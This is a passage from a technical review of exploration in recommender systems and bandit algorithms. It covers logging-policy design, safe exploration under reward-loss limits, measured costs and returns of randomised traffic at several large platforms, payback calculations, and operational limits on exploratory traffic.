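| Reward rates only | Proportional to r / (c + r²) | 22% | 78% |
| Target policy only | Same as the target policy | 50% | 50% |
| Both | Proportional to π√r | 33% | 67% |

The first three rows are minimax choices, meaning that they minimise the worst possible error. If the target policy could be anything, the worst case is a policy that always takes a poorly covered action. If the operator also knows nothing about the rewards, it can only protect itself by covering all actions equally. In the second row, c is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

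Operators often know a few candidate policies but not which one they will evaluate. The formula still works if they replace π(a) with the square root of the average of π(a)² over the candidates. Suppose nine of ten equally likely candidates always use a dispatch multiplier of 1.1, one always uses 1.2, and both settings have similar reward rates. The best log uses 1.2 in 25% of rounds. This is more than 10% because the estimate for a candidate that the log barely covers has an error large enough to raise the average across all ten.

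The reward estimates also need correcting for noise. Douglas and colleagues move each estimate part of the way towards the average for its context. The fraction of the distance it moves is the noise variance divided by the total variance of the estimates. If half of the variance is noise, a song's estimated rate of 16% becomes 13% in a context where the average is 10%. The operator can estimate the fraction from earlier records that it did not use to train the reward model. In simulations, this correction often made the designed log more accurate than running the target policy live.

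### A small personalised log against a large uniform one

The choice of behaviour policy matters most when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated 10,000 actions. The first had a reward rate near 10%, and each later action's rate was 99% of the one before. The target policy chose with equal probability among the ten best actions. A personalised behaviour policy chose with equal probability among the ten that looked best according to noisy reward estimates. 1,000 records from this behaviour policy gave the same accuracy as 100,000 from a uniform policy.

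The uniform log did so badly because only one record in 1,000 contains an action that the target policy would take, and that record gets a weight of 1,000. In a log of 1,000 records, a single success on such a record adds 1 to the estimate, although the true value is about 0.095. The estimate is 0 about nine times out of ten, and usually 1 otherwise. Even with 100,000 records, the standard error is about 0.03, or a third of the true value.

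This result doesn't make narrow logging safe, because the personalised policy and the target policy in the simulation both favoured high-reward actions. A target policy that used ten other actions would have no support in the personalised log, however good those actions were. The personalised log probably also missed some of the simulated target policy's actions, because the noise in the estimates was much larger than the 1% differences between neighbouring actions. Collecting more records keeps reducing the uniform log's error but cannot remove the resulting bias from the personalised log.

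Three simple families of policy lie between uniform choice and always taking the action that looks best:

- **Top-k** chooses equally among the k actions with the highest estimated rewards and never tries the others.
- **Softmax** gives each action a probability proportional to exp(α r̂(a)), where a larger α concentrates the traffic more.
- **Power-normalised** logging gives each action a probability proportional to r̂(a)ᵈ, where a larger d does the same.

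In further simulations with a target policy that chose among 200 actions, the best top-k policy had about one fiftieth of the mean squared error of the best softmax policy, with both 1,000 records (best k = 181) and 100,000 records (best k = 249). Softmax wastes traffic when there are many poor actions. With α = 70, an action with a 10% reward rate gets about 1,100 times the probability of one that never earns a reward, but 100,000 actions that never earn a reward still get as much traffic together as about 90 actions with a 10% reward rate. The best power-normalised policy came close to top-k and gives every action some probability, so it is the better choice when the future target policy is uncertain.

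Leaving out an action can still reduce the total error in a small log, because the bias this adds is limited, while the variance from including the action can be very large. Douglas and colleagues prove that including an action is certain to reduce the error if its probability exceeds 1 / (r(a) × (m + 1)), where m is the expected number of records in that context. For a song with a 2% reward rate and 1,000 records, the threshold is about 5%. Below it, including the song may lower or raise the error. Minimising the error without other checks can produce a useless log. If the log contains only actions that the target policy never takes, the estimate is always exactly 0, so it has no variance but gives no information about the policy.

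### Exploring within a permitted loss

None of these designs limits the harm to users during collection. The usual way to limit it is to follow the production policy for most decisions and choose an action uniformly at random for the rest. Suppose the production policy earns a reward in 10% of decisions and uniform choice in 6%. If a share ε of the traffic is uniform, the mixture earns a reward in 10 − 4ε percent of decisions. If the operator is willing to lose 1% of the production reward, the mixture must earn at least 9.9%, so ε can be at most 2.5%. With 100 actions, this guarantees each action only 0.025% of the traffic.

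Before the experiment, the operator may not know that uniform choice earns 6%. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) requires the behaviour policy to earn at least a fraction α of the production reward, whatever the true reward rates are. The policy must therefore choose each action with at least α times its production probability. If it chose one action less often than that, and only that action earned a reward, the policy would earn less than the required fraction.

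They judge a log by its least-tried action, which can receive the largest importance weight. By this measure, the usual mixture is generally not the best safe policy, because it uses some of its uniform draws on actions that the production policy already tries often. Their alternative, water-filling, multiplies every production probability by α, which frees a share 1 − α of the traffic. It gives this share to the least-tried action until that action's probability matches the next lowest, then raises both together until they match the third, and continues until the share is used up.

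In their example, α is 0.8 and there are three actions. Scaling gives 8%, 24% and 48%, which leaves 20% to distribute. The first action needs 16 points to reach 24%, and the first two then share the remaining 4 points:

| Action | Production | Production plus uniform | Water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20.5% | 26% |
| Second | 30% | 31.5% | 26% |
| Third | 60% | 48% | 48% |

The least-tried action gets 26% of the traffic instead of 20.5%, so collecting a given number of records for it takes about 21% fewer decisions. But a permitted loss of 20% is very generous. With a limit of 1%, the least-tried action gets 10.9% instead of 10.5%.

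Water-filling makes no difference for many live systems. Zhu and Kveton show that the usual mixture is already optimal if the production probabilities take at most two distinct values. This is true of any deterministic policy, which always takes one action and never the others, and of the delivery service, which uses a multiplier of 1.0 in 96% of rounds and each other multiplier in 1%. With a limit of 1%, both methods raise the probability of each uncommon multiplier to about 1.24%.

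An operator with a plausible range for each action's reward rate can explore more, because it can cut one action below its safe minimum and make up the loss with another. Zhu and Kveton turn this into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that software solves quickly. In one of their examples, α is 0.9 and the production policy takes the first of two actions 20% of the time. The usual mixture raises this to 23%. If earlier data show that the first action is probably the worse one, their method can still raise it to 33%. If the first action is probably the better one, the method can use both equally, because moving traffic away from a bad production choice doesn't lower the reward.

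By the same reasoning, the earlier permitted loss of 0.1 percentage points allows an operator to give 10% of the traffic to an action that earns 9%, but only 1.25% to one that earns 2%. The operator can therefore test slightly worse actions on more traffic than much worse ones, provided that its estimates are right.

In experiments with 100 actions described by a few features, Zhu and Kveton found that their method estimated rewards almost as well as an unconstrained design when the safety limit was loose, and better than the usual mixture at all limits. They conclude that safety may reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. But they drew the production policies at random, so these policies were neither especially good nor concentrated on one action. A real production policy is usually both, which leaves less room to explore without losing reward.

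### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Raising the probability of the least-tried action suits an operator that wants to learn a new policy and could end up choosing any action. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) addresses the narrower task of measuring how much better or worse one known target policy is than the production policy. Only actions that the two policies use at different rates affect the answer. With no safety limit and no knowledge of the rewards, the best probability for each action is proportional to the size of the difference between its rates under the two policies.

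Suppose the production policy uses three actions in 40%, 10% and 50% of decisions, and the target policy uses them in 10%, 40% and 50%. Both policies use the third action equally often, so it doesn't affect the difference in their values, and exploration should split its traffic equally between the first two. By the measure of error that Wan and colleagues minimise, uniform exploration needs 1.5 times as many records as this split for the same precision. A pooled log from an A/B test needs twice as many, and a log from the target policy alone needs about three times as many. If both policies are deterministic and always choose different actions, the best design is an A/B test with two equal groups.

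A safety limit changes the best settings. If the service may lose at most 10% of the production reward and knows nothing about the reward rates, it must choose the three actions at least 36%, 9% and 45% of the time. It is best to give all of the remaining 10% to the second action, raising it to 19%. Using the target policy for that 10% instead would raise the second action to only 13%, and the comparison would need about 29% more records.

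Wan and colleagues tested the approach on simulated problems with ten actions and 500 new records. It gave smaller errors and detected real improvements more often than either the usual mixture or the method of Zhu and Kveton. Plain A/B tests and uniform exploration were slightly more accurate when the permitted loss was very small, but they exceeded that loss. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Taking the Counterfactual Online*, apply the same principle to search rankings. Their algorithm chooses which rankings to show to minimise the variance of the estimated difference in click rates between two systems.

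### Adding to a log that already exists

Operators usually start with some data. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, ask which new records would best complement an old log. The answer depends on how the analyst weights the two batches. If each record's weight uses the propensity of the policy that produced it, the old log reduces the error but doesn't affect which new policy is best.

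Tucker and Joachims instead treat both batches as one log from a combined policy. If the new batch makes up a share s of all records, the combined propensity is

(1 − s) × old probability + s × new probability.

This estimator never has a larger variance than the one with separate weights, and it is unbiased if every action the target policy might take has a nonzero probability under at least one of the two policies. The operator then chooses the new probabilities to bring the combined log as close as possible to the ideal one.

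Suppose the delivery service has 100,000 old rounds, 96% with a multiplier of 1.0 and 1% with each other multiplier. It plans to collect another 100,000 to evaluate a policy that uses 1.0 and 1.2 half the time each. If both settings have similar reward rates, the best new batch uses 1.2 in 97.5% of rounds and 1.0 in 2.5%, because the old log has plenty of rounds at 1.0. With separate weights, the service would collect half of the new batch at 1.0.

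A new action, such as a film that has just entered the catalogue, always gets some of the new traffic if the target policy might choose it, even if the operator's guess about its reward is wrong. Tucker and Joachims point out that the operator usually expects the target policy to be better, so moving the data towards it should raise the average reward. But the method has no safety limit, so if that expectation is wrong, nearly all the customers in the new batch get the worse setting. The service would need a separate limit on the size of the batch.

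### Trying only what the log cannot answer

An operator that wants to find the best policy, not just evaluate one, can use the algorithm of Tran-The and colleagues to decide when a live trial is worthwhile. The algorithm scores each familiar action by the reward predicted from the log, and each untried action by the highest reward that is still plausible. It runs a live trial only if an untried action scores highest, and then updates that action's plausible range.

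Suppose the log shows that 80% of rounds are on time at 1.0, and the service has never used 1.2. With no data on 1.2, it could be on time in every round, so the algorithm tries it. If 1.2 is on time in 70% of rounds, an upper limit set two standard errors above the observed rate falls below 80% after about 84 trials, and the algorithm stops trying it. The algorithm therefore uses fewer trials on a clearly bad action than on one that is nearly as good as the best.

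A refined version also skips a trial if the logged action for the same context already looks good enough. In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them familiar, it needed about 20% as many live trials as a purely online algorithm, which ignores the log. But in that simulation it started with reward estimates for the 12 familiar actions that were set close to the truth. On three public classification data sets, where the algorithms had to learn these estimates from limited data, the basic version did about as well as the purely online algorithm. The refined version made the fewest errors on all three, and a purely offline method made the most.

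The main risk is that the algorithm never tests familiar actions again. If the log's estimate for 1.0 is wrong, or traffic patterns have changed since the service recorded the log, the error affects every later comparison. An operator can reduce this risk by treating old records as less reliable or by occasionally sampling the familiar actions.

The problem is harder on a video platform, where millions of new items arrive every day with no history. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Google that reserves some traffic for new items, which compete for it only with one another. Giving each item an equal share would waste traffic, because some items would become popular anyway, some would fail however often the system showed them, and others would succeed with slightly more than an equal share.

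Wang and colleagues call an item discoverable if the main recommender shows it at least a set number of times after exploration. They train a model to predict the probability of this from the item's features, users' early responses and the number of times the exploration system shows it. The system then sorts items by the probability predicted for the maximum number of times it may show each one.

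Suppose, using invented numbers, that the maximum is 1,000 views and the thresholds are 80% and 20%. An item with a predicted probability of 95% at 1,000 views gets only as many views as it needs to reach 80%, perhaps 300. An item at 50% gets all 1,000. An item at 10% gets views depending on how well users respond, so it still has a chance if the model has misjudged it. When the number of new items grows faster than exploration traffic, the system cuts the views for items below 20%.

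The model separates discoverable items from others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After launch, exploration traffic moved from popular items to less popular ones, and Wang and colleagues report a measurable effect on the platform's main metrics, though they give no figure for it. The prediction score doesn't show how much users gained. An item counts as discoverable when the main recommender starts to show it, so if that recommender underrates some kinds of video, the exploration system can learn to give them less traffic too.

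## What does randomised traffic cost users, and what does it return?

Suppose the delivery service's random draw picks a multiplier of 1.2 on a busy evening, and a customer's dinner arrives late. The service can measure that delay within the hour. The customer may also order less often for months, but the service will notice only if it tracks the same customers for that long. The courier, the restaurant and customers waiting for other orders may also lose something, but the record of the late order doesn't include them. The benefit is just as easy to miss, because it comes through a better model that serves everybody.

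### The loss during the experiment

An operator can estimate the immediate loss by comparing the randomised slice with ordinary traffic over the same period. The total loss is the share of decisions that are random multiplied by the average loss per random decision. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, exploring in 8% of decisions for nine months lowered the average score by 0.57% in one simulated world and 0.49% in another. If the exploratory decisions caused the whole loss, each lost about 6% to 7% of the average score. The score is a proxy for the cash finally recovered, so the loss of cash could be different.

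The loss also depends on how quickly the system stops showing poor items. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a YouTube system that tests newly uploaded videos on a small share of traffic and typically takes 45 minutes to use a viewer's response. Adding a 40-minute delay reduced the total reward from explored videos by 22.8%, because the system took longer to identify the poor ones.

Exploration can harm some users without changing the average. If it makes the service 0.1% better for nine users in ten and 0.9% worse for the tenth, the average stays the same. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that some users stop benefiting from additional exploration at lower levels than others. Operators usually raise exploration until an overall metric falls, and by then some users may have been worse off for a long time.

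### A random row on a streaming service

Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, tried to keep the immediate loss small by choosing where on the page to explore. They worked on a television streaming service that has more than 100 million monthly users and a home page made of stacked rows. They looked for a position that many users reach but watch little from, and chose one that is visible in about 10% of sessions and accounts for about 1% of engagement. There they put a row called "Something Completely Different", filled with titles drawn uniformly at random from a good-quality pool.

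A second group of users instead got random titles in the personalised row near the top of the page. The researchers designed both tests to put the same amount of engagement at risk. For example, if the personalised row brings in 20% of engagement, random titles in 5% of its positions put 1% of total engagement at risk. A control group saw no random titles.

| Placement of the random titles | Change in engagement | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
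|---|---|---|---|
| Separate row, far down the page | +0.28% | 0.062 | −0.01% to +0.57% |
| Inside the personalised row | −0.13% | 0.431 | −0.45% to +0.19% |

The intervals follow from the reported p-values. Neither result is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that exploration was harmless. The result for the personalised row is compatible with a loss of 0.45%, almost half of the engagement the researchers put at risk. The evidence that the separate row did no harm is much better, because a loss of more than about 0.01% is unlikely there. The two placements differ by 0.41 points, or about 2.6 standard errors if the three groups were the same size, which would be fairly strong evidence that placement matters.

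Chen and Hegde then used the data from the random row to build a new source of recommendations. For each pair of titles A and B, they added up how much users who had already watched A engaged with B when it appeared in the random row. The system then suggested B to other users who had watched A. Adding this source raised engagement by 0.94% (p < 0.001).

That is a large gain for a home page, but the control group had no extra source of suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the random data and how much came from adding another source. A third group, with the same kind of source built from ordinary viewing data, would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

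### Effects that outlast the session

Exploration can drive users away from a recommender, just as badly chosen prompts can drive them away from a health app. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) includes this risk in its model. *UnifiedRL* (2024), a paper on a large video recommender, calls such losses "unacceptable".

Such departures are hard to measure. Suppose the delivery service has a million customers, normally loses 5% of them a month, and puts 5,000 in the slice for a month. By the usual sizing rule, it can reliably detect an increase in the loss rate only if the rate reaches about 5.9%. It could easily miss a rise to 5.5%, which would mean a tenth more customers leaving.

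*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) adds that return visits are sparse and delayed, and that each recommendation is only partly responsible for them. It therefore looks for behaviour within a session that predicts whether a user will come back, such as deep engagement with varied content. This behaviour can be measured sooner than return visits, but an experiment can increase it without bringing more users back.

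The best evidence on slow effects comes from advertising. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a Google paper, explains that users change their behaviour in response to a product, so a short test may not predict the final effect. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this at the internet radio service Pandora. According to an abstract of the study from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), the experiment divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising, with the highest group hearing more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest. Each listener stayed in the same group for 21 months, and the measured sensitivity to advertising was three times what a month-long test would have shown.

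*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a similar delay in an 18-month experiment on more than seven million Pandora users. The effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

These listeners had the same worse setting month after month. A customer who gets one odd dispatch decision in 200 has much less to react to, so when the randomised traffic is spread thinly across users, the factor of three is closer to an upper guide than a forecast. It is more relevant when an operator keeps the same users in the randomised slice for a long time.

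Frequently changing which users are in the randomised slice, as YouTube does with the traffic that tries out new videos, prevents any user from getting a long run of bad service. But it also makes lasting effects almost impossible to measure, because after a few weeks nearly everyone has been in the slice and no untouched group remains. To measure slow effects, an operator has to keep some people in fixed groups. Facebook did this for more than nine years, starting in 2013, by switching off ads for a random 0.5% of its users.

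### Effects on people outside the slice

Exploration also moves money and attention between people who supply the service. When a video platform gives a slot to an unknown creator, an established one loses it. A random reserve price in an ad auction can change what advertisers pay, and a random dispatch multiplier can send a courier on a wasted trip. User metrics such as viewing time don't include these effects, so the operator has to measure them separately, for example as views per creator, cost per click or courier earnings per hour.

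Comparing the randomised slice with other traffic cannot detect delays that affect both equally, which is a limitation of any test that randomises individual orders. The control bucket in the Bing experiment had a similar weakness, because the same people could see both kinds of page.

Some of these outside effects are benefits. In one of Google's experiments on short videos, the number of successful new videos kept growing faster in the group with exploration. Su and colleagues found that creators in that group produced more videos that went on to succeed. This matters to the platform in the long run, but a viewer's session metrics would barely show it.

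### Separating the cost from the return

To measure the return on exploration, an operator needs to know how exploratory training data affects a model's quality. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) separated this from the effect of showing users exploratory videos, using a four-week test on Facebook Watch, a video service. They independently varied whether users saw exploratory videos and whether the model that ranked their videos had trained on exploratory data. Exploratory videos made up about 6% of those shown to users who got them. The engineers removed some ordinary records from the training data of the model that used exploratory data, so that both models trained on the same amount.

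| Users see exploratory videos | Model trained on exploratory data | Engagement compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

The first row is the engagement lost by showing the exploratory videos. If the loss came entirely from the 6% of videos that were exploratory, they earned about 9% less engagement on average than the videos they replaced. The second row is the engagement gained from the data. Adding the two gives a net loss of 0.25%, so the neutral result in the last row doesn't establish that the gain had made up for the loss within four weeks.

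Mahajan and colleagues also counted strong creator connections, cases where a user engages repeatedly with the same creator. These rose by 3.50% when users had both the exploratory videos and the better model. Such connections correlate strongly with later engagement, so the benefits may continue to grow, although people who form many connections may simply be keener viewers.

To pick exploratory videos, the system chose creators similar to those the user already liked, filtered out low-quality ones, and showed a promising creator more often as evidence came in. A cruder design, such as picking videos uniformly at random, would probably have been worse for users.

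In 2019, YouTube engineers reported an earlier experiment in which the users who got partly random choices were also the ones who benefited. They were working on one of several models that nominate videos for a separate ranking system. They first let the model choose partly at random for a small share of users, without changing how it was trained, and found no significant change in viewing time. They then divided all users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. One of the 5% groups got partly random choices, and the other two groups always got the model's top choices.

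One model trained on data from the 90% and the first small group, and served both groups. The other trained on data from the 90% and the random group, and served the random group. The two models therefore had the same amount of training data, and only about one record in 19 came from a different group. Viewing time was a statistically significant 0.07% higher in the random group. These users also saw the random choices, so the figure includes any viewing time immediately lost as a result.

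The gain is small, but so was the change to the data, and the engineers expected more from a full launch. The randomness was also mild. The model drew from videos it already scored highly, because the engineers thought uniform random choice would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. The result therefore supports mild exploration among high-scoring videos but provides little evidence about wider exploration. For comparison, a later change to the training algorithm raised viewing time by 0.85%. The two gains can't be added, since each experiment started from a different production system.

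### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the return

In most A/B tests, the models for both groups are trained on one pooled log. If the treatment group explores and finds a good new product, the control group's model learns about it too. The test therefore understates the benefit of exploration, because only the treatment group's results include the failed trials, while both groups' results improve from the successes.

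Search at Amazon shows how this happens. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023), in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, explain that a product's ranking depends heavily on how often earlier shoppers clicked on it after the same search. Suppose the treatment group sees a new kettle in its results and many shoppers click on it. Its click rate rises, and the next day it appears near the top for both groups.

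Musgrave and colleagues therefore assigned whole search phrases to treatment or control. For example, everyone who searched for "kettle" might get extra exploration, while those who searched for "toaster" might not. Clicks on kettles do little to change the results for toasters, so most of what the system learned from the extra exploration affected only the treatment group. The change they tested ranked new products by an optimistic estimate of their click rate, which gave them more chances to appear. They tested it twice, once by user and once by search phrase.

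| Randomised by | Change in all purchases (95% interval) | Change in purchases of new products (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| User | −0.02% (−0.21% to +0.17%) | +0.48% (−0.24% to +1.21%) |
| Search phrase | +0.66% (+0.28% to +1.03%) | +2.21% (+0.23% to +4.19%) |

This is some of the clearest evidence that exploration has a net benefit. The intervals for all purchases don't overlap, and the 0.66% gain already accounts for the failed trials, because shoppers who used the treated phrases saw those too. The previous system already gave new products some help, so the gain comes from increasing exploration.

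Randomising by search phrase can miss effects that carry over from one search to another. If poor kettle results make a shopper trust Amazon less, the loss may appear later in a search for toasters, which could be in either group. The results are also noisy because a few very popular phrases account for much of the traffic. The researchers reduced this noise by predicting each phrase's purchases from its earlier history and comparing only the deviations from those predictions.

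### When the test picks the wrong winner

Sharing data between learners can reverse the result of a test. Suppose 80% of the delivery service's rounds are on time at a setting of 1.0 and 82% at 1.2, but early bad luck has made 1.2 look worse. A greedy learner, which always uses the setting with the best average so far, stays at 1.0 if it has only its own data, and gets 80%. A second learner explores, discovers that 1.2 is better, and then uses it in 95% of rounds and 1.0 in the rest, which gets 81.9%. If the two share data, the greedy learner also finds that 1.2 is better, uses it in every round, and gets 82%, slightly more than the learner that explored.

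If an A/B test pools the two learners' logs, the greedy learner also trains on the data showing that 1.2 is better. It then gets 82%, because it uses 1.2 every time and does no exploration. This puts it 0.1 points ahead in the test, although it would be 1.9 points behind if the service ran it alone.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal happens for several standard algorithms when the worse one does worse because it explores too little. If it does worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the better algorithm. The paper measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best option. The greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to time when it runs alone but stays below a constant when it shares data with an exploring learner.

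They also suggest a check that uses the normal gradual launch of a new system. The operator gives more traffic to the apparent winner and watches the average over both groups. If that average falls, the apparent winner was probably relying on the other group's exploration. The check won't work well if demand is changing at the same time, such as during a holiday.

In ad auctions, pooling records from both test groups can distort tests of models that don't explore deliberately. Only the winning ad produces a record, so models that rank ads differently log different ads. *BAFF* (2026) considers dropping records on which the two models would have decided very differently, which reduces the bias but leaves less training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the records and weights each by the estimated probability that it came from the model's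 own group.

To measure how exploration affects a model, Su and colleagues kept separate logs for two groups of users, one with exploration and one without, and trained a model on each log. They served both models the same way, without exploration, so only the training data differed. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied users significantly better, and its advantage was still growing after three months, so a two-week test would have missed much of the gain.

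### A larger catalogue

Exploration can also help users by giving more videos a chance to find an audience. A test that divides only the users can't measure this benefit, because both groups watch the same videos, and a video that becomes popular through exploration is popular in both. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well, so that users in the treatment and control groups saw only their own group's videos. Each group got the same percentage of the videos as of the users, such as 5% of each, because exploration by 5% of users would hardly change the whole catalogue.

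The treatment group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped being eligible for these slots once it had received a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the positive responses it got afterwards. Compared with the control group, 119% more videos got over 100 such responses within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds of 10,000, one million and ten million responses, so exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences.

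To test whether more successful videos make users more satisfied, the researchers hid a random share of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in successful videos, and the fall grew over time. The researchers infer that enlarging the catalogue would have the opposite effect.

The inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding videos that people already like isn't the exact reverse of finding new ones. Su and colleagues also expect the benefit to level off at some size. Their six-week test of a ranking system with built-in exploration provides more direct evidence. Each group received 0.3% of traffic, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily under exploration. Users in this test may have benefited even while the system explored, perhaps because people who watch short videos like new ones.

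### The cost of a clean measurement

Dividing both users and videos into small closed groups can itself reduce viewing time. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Snap for new and little-known posts, using groups that had the same recommendation policy and differed only in catalogue size. One group of 10% of viewers could see such posts from 70% of creators, and another group of 10% could see them from only 10% of creators. Viewing time on these posts was 12.3% lower in the second group. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, it was 29.8% lower.

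The loss for the whole feed was about a tenth as large, because viewers still had all their usual content. But an experiment on exploration is meant to measure how people respond to new posts. Creators in the two smallest cells also reached fewer viewers and submitted 2.4% and 3.6% fewer posts.

Shen and colleagues explain the loss by supposing that each viewer watches the best match among the available posts. With fewer posts, the best match is worse. If excellent matches are rare but not extremely rare, keeping a fraction p of the posts lowers engagement by

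1 − p^(1/α),

where α describes how quickly better matches become rarer. They fitted α = 14.9 for viewing time from the first comparison, in which p is 10/70. For the 2% cell the formula then predicts a loss of 21.3%, well short of the actual 29.8%, so it is too optimistic for very small groups. Under this formula the loss depends only on the fraction kept, and a bigger platform gets no relief. Keeping the loss to 5% would require 47% of all creators and viewers in each group, which leaves room for one experiment at a time.

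In a normal A/B test of this kind, both groups have equally small catalogues, so most of the loss cancels in the comparison. Isolating the groups therefore doesn't explain Google's finding of 50% more successful videos. But Google tested exploration in a catalogue a small fraction of the real size, and finding one more good video may be worth more or less when viewers can choose from the full catalogue.

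### Working out the payback

For an operator, the basic sum is simple. If a share f of traffic loses a fraction ℓ of its normal value for T days, and the data lead to a gain g on all traffic, the gain repays the loss in

f × ℓ × T / g days.

Suppose the delivery service randomises 0.5% of its traffic for four weeks, and those decisions are worth 10% less than usual. The total loss is 0.005 × 0.10 × 28 = 0.014 days of normal business, or about 20 minutes. If the service finds a policy that is 0.5% better for everyone, it recovers that loss in about three days.

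| Gain on all traffic | Days to repay the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.15% | 9.3 |
| 0.07% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 140 |
| None | Never |

The 10% loss is close to the 9% loss per exploratory video on Facebook Watch. If slow effects made the true loss three times as large, as they did for advertising on Pandora, a gain of 0.5% would still offset it in less than nine days. The size of the gain is much less certain. If only one such experiment in ten finds a 0.5% improvement, that improvement has to offset the losses from all ten, which takes 28 days at the original 10% loss. This assumes that the improvement lasts that long and that engineers were not about to find it some other way.

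In a catalogue that changes every day, exploration never ends, so the operator has to compare a continuing loss with a continuing gain. *Online Matching* reports both for YouTube. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.16% among users in a 1% slice that tried out new videos, and rose by 0.08% among the other 99% because of the videos discovered in that slice. Weighted by traffic, the gain was about 50 times the loss. In a larger version with a 2% slice, engagement fell by 0.19% in the slice and rose by 0.15% outside it, a ratio of about 39.

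These ratios use the new system's entire gain, which came partly from its matching algorithm and not only from the slice. A simpler algorithm that also explored on 1% of traffic gained only 0.03%. The return on the same amount of exploration can therefore vary widely, depending on how engineers use the data.

If the delivery service keeps the same customers in the slice for all four weeks, each of them loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of normal service. The better policy gains them 0.5% of a normal day's service each day, so it takes 560 days to make up the loss, while everyone else benefits from the first day. Redrawing the slice every few hours spreads the loss over more customers, and the better policy then makes up the average customer's loss in about three days.

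A customer who quits the service after a late dinner never benefits from any later improvement. Suppose 1% of the customers in a fixed slice leave for good because of the experiment. They make up 0.005% of all customers, so losing them cancels only about a hundredth of the gain. Judged by the total gain alone, the operator has little reason to protect them.

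## What limits are placed on exploratory traffic, and who bears the cost?

Exploration can seriously harm a few customers even when the average result is good, so an operator needs limits that hold whatever the expected benefit. But each limit also keeps some data out of the log. The table lists six limits in the order they apply, from the design of an experiment to its end.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Coverage it removes |
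|---|---|---|
| Excluding unacceptable actions | Harm that the operator can foresee | Everything about those actions |
| An exploration band | A very unusual single decision | All settings outside the band |
| A cap on traffic share | A large total loss | Rare situations and long runs of unusual decisions |
| Staged increases | A faulty design that reaches many users at once | Rare outcomes and crowding effects in the early stages |
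| Guardrail metrics with a stopping rule | A loss that continues unnoticed | Later records of settings that started badly |
| Rollback | Further harm after the operator finds a problem | The long-run effects of the setting |

### Limits set in advance

An excluded action has a propensity of zero, so the operator can never tell from the log whether excluding it was right. For example, the delivery service might forbid a multiplier of 0.8 for orders that have already waited forty minutes. This protects the customers, but the service will never learn from its own data how batching affects such orders.

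The search company Yandex used human judgements to decide where to explore. *Selective Exploration of Commercial Documents in Web Search* (Shishkin, Gladkikh and Vorobev, 2016) concerns searches by people who want to buy something. Assessors grade pages as Perfect, Excellent, Good, Fair or Bad. Many Good pages offer similar products that differ only in brand, model or price, and an assessor can hardly tell which ones users will prefer. The engineers therefore gave more exploration to pages that more closely resembled Good ones, and expected little benefit from exploring Fair and Bad pages.

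The engineers also tried not to move Perfect and Excellent pages, because users know these pages and expect them in their usual places. Moving them confuses users and makes their clicks a poor guide to their preferences. The engineers suggest exploring these pages separately, by keeping a new order in place until users get used to it and only then collecting feedback. They report that their method beat standard exploration algorithms in large experiments on real user feedback. But the method relies on the assessors, and if they wrongly grade a useful page as Fair, the system is unlikely to detect the mistake.

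An exploration band keeps each draw close to the production setting. If the delivery service stays between 0.95 and 1.05, no customer gets a round at 1.2, but the service also can't find the better setting at 0.6 in the earlier two-peak example. A band on each setting does not limit how the settings combine. If the software draws ten settings independently and uniformly, about one decision in a million has all ten in the worst quarter of their bands. The service can also limit the total distance from production, but it then loses data on such combinations.

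A cap on traffic share limits the total loss but leaves very little data on rare situations. If a flood affects 100 rounds in a million, a 0.5% slice of those million rounds contains, on average, half a flood round. The cap also does not limit how many random settings one customer receives. If each order has a 0.5% chance of a random setting, about 7% of customers who order 300 times a year will get at least four. A separate limit per customer would prevent this, but the service would then have to record that the propensity of unusual settings falls to zero once a customer reaches the limit.

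### Limits that act during the experiment

An operator can start with a tiny share of traffic and raise it in stages, as ByteDance did on Douyin, from 0.1% to 10%. The first stage can catch only large problems. Suppose the delivery service handles a million orders a day, and 2% arrive very late. At 0.1% of traffic, it gets 1,000 experimental orders a day. With the usual 80% power, detecting a rise in very late orders to 4% takes about 500 orders, or half a day. Detecting a rise to 2.2% takes about 40,000 orders, or 40 days at 0.1% of traffic but less than ten hours at 10%.

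Early stages also can't show what happens when many orders compete for the same couriers under the new setting. Because the experimental share grows, most records of the new setting come from the later stages. If those stages fall in the last week of December, an analyst who uses one average propensity for the whole month will confuse the effect of the setting with that of the holidays. Recording the propensity in force at each decision prevents this.

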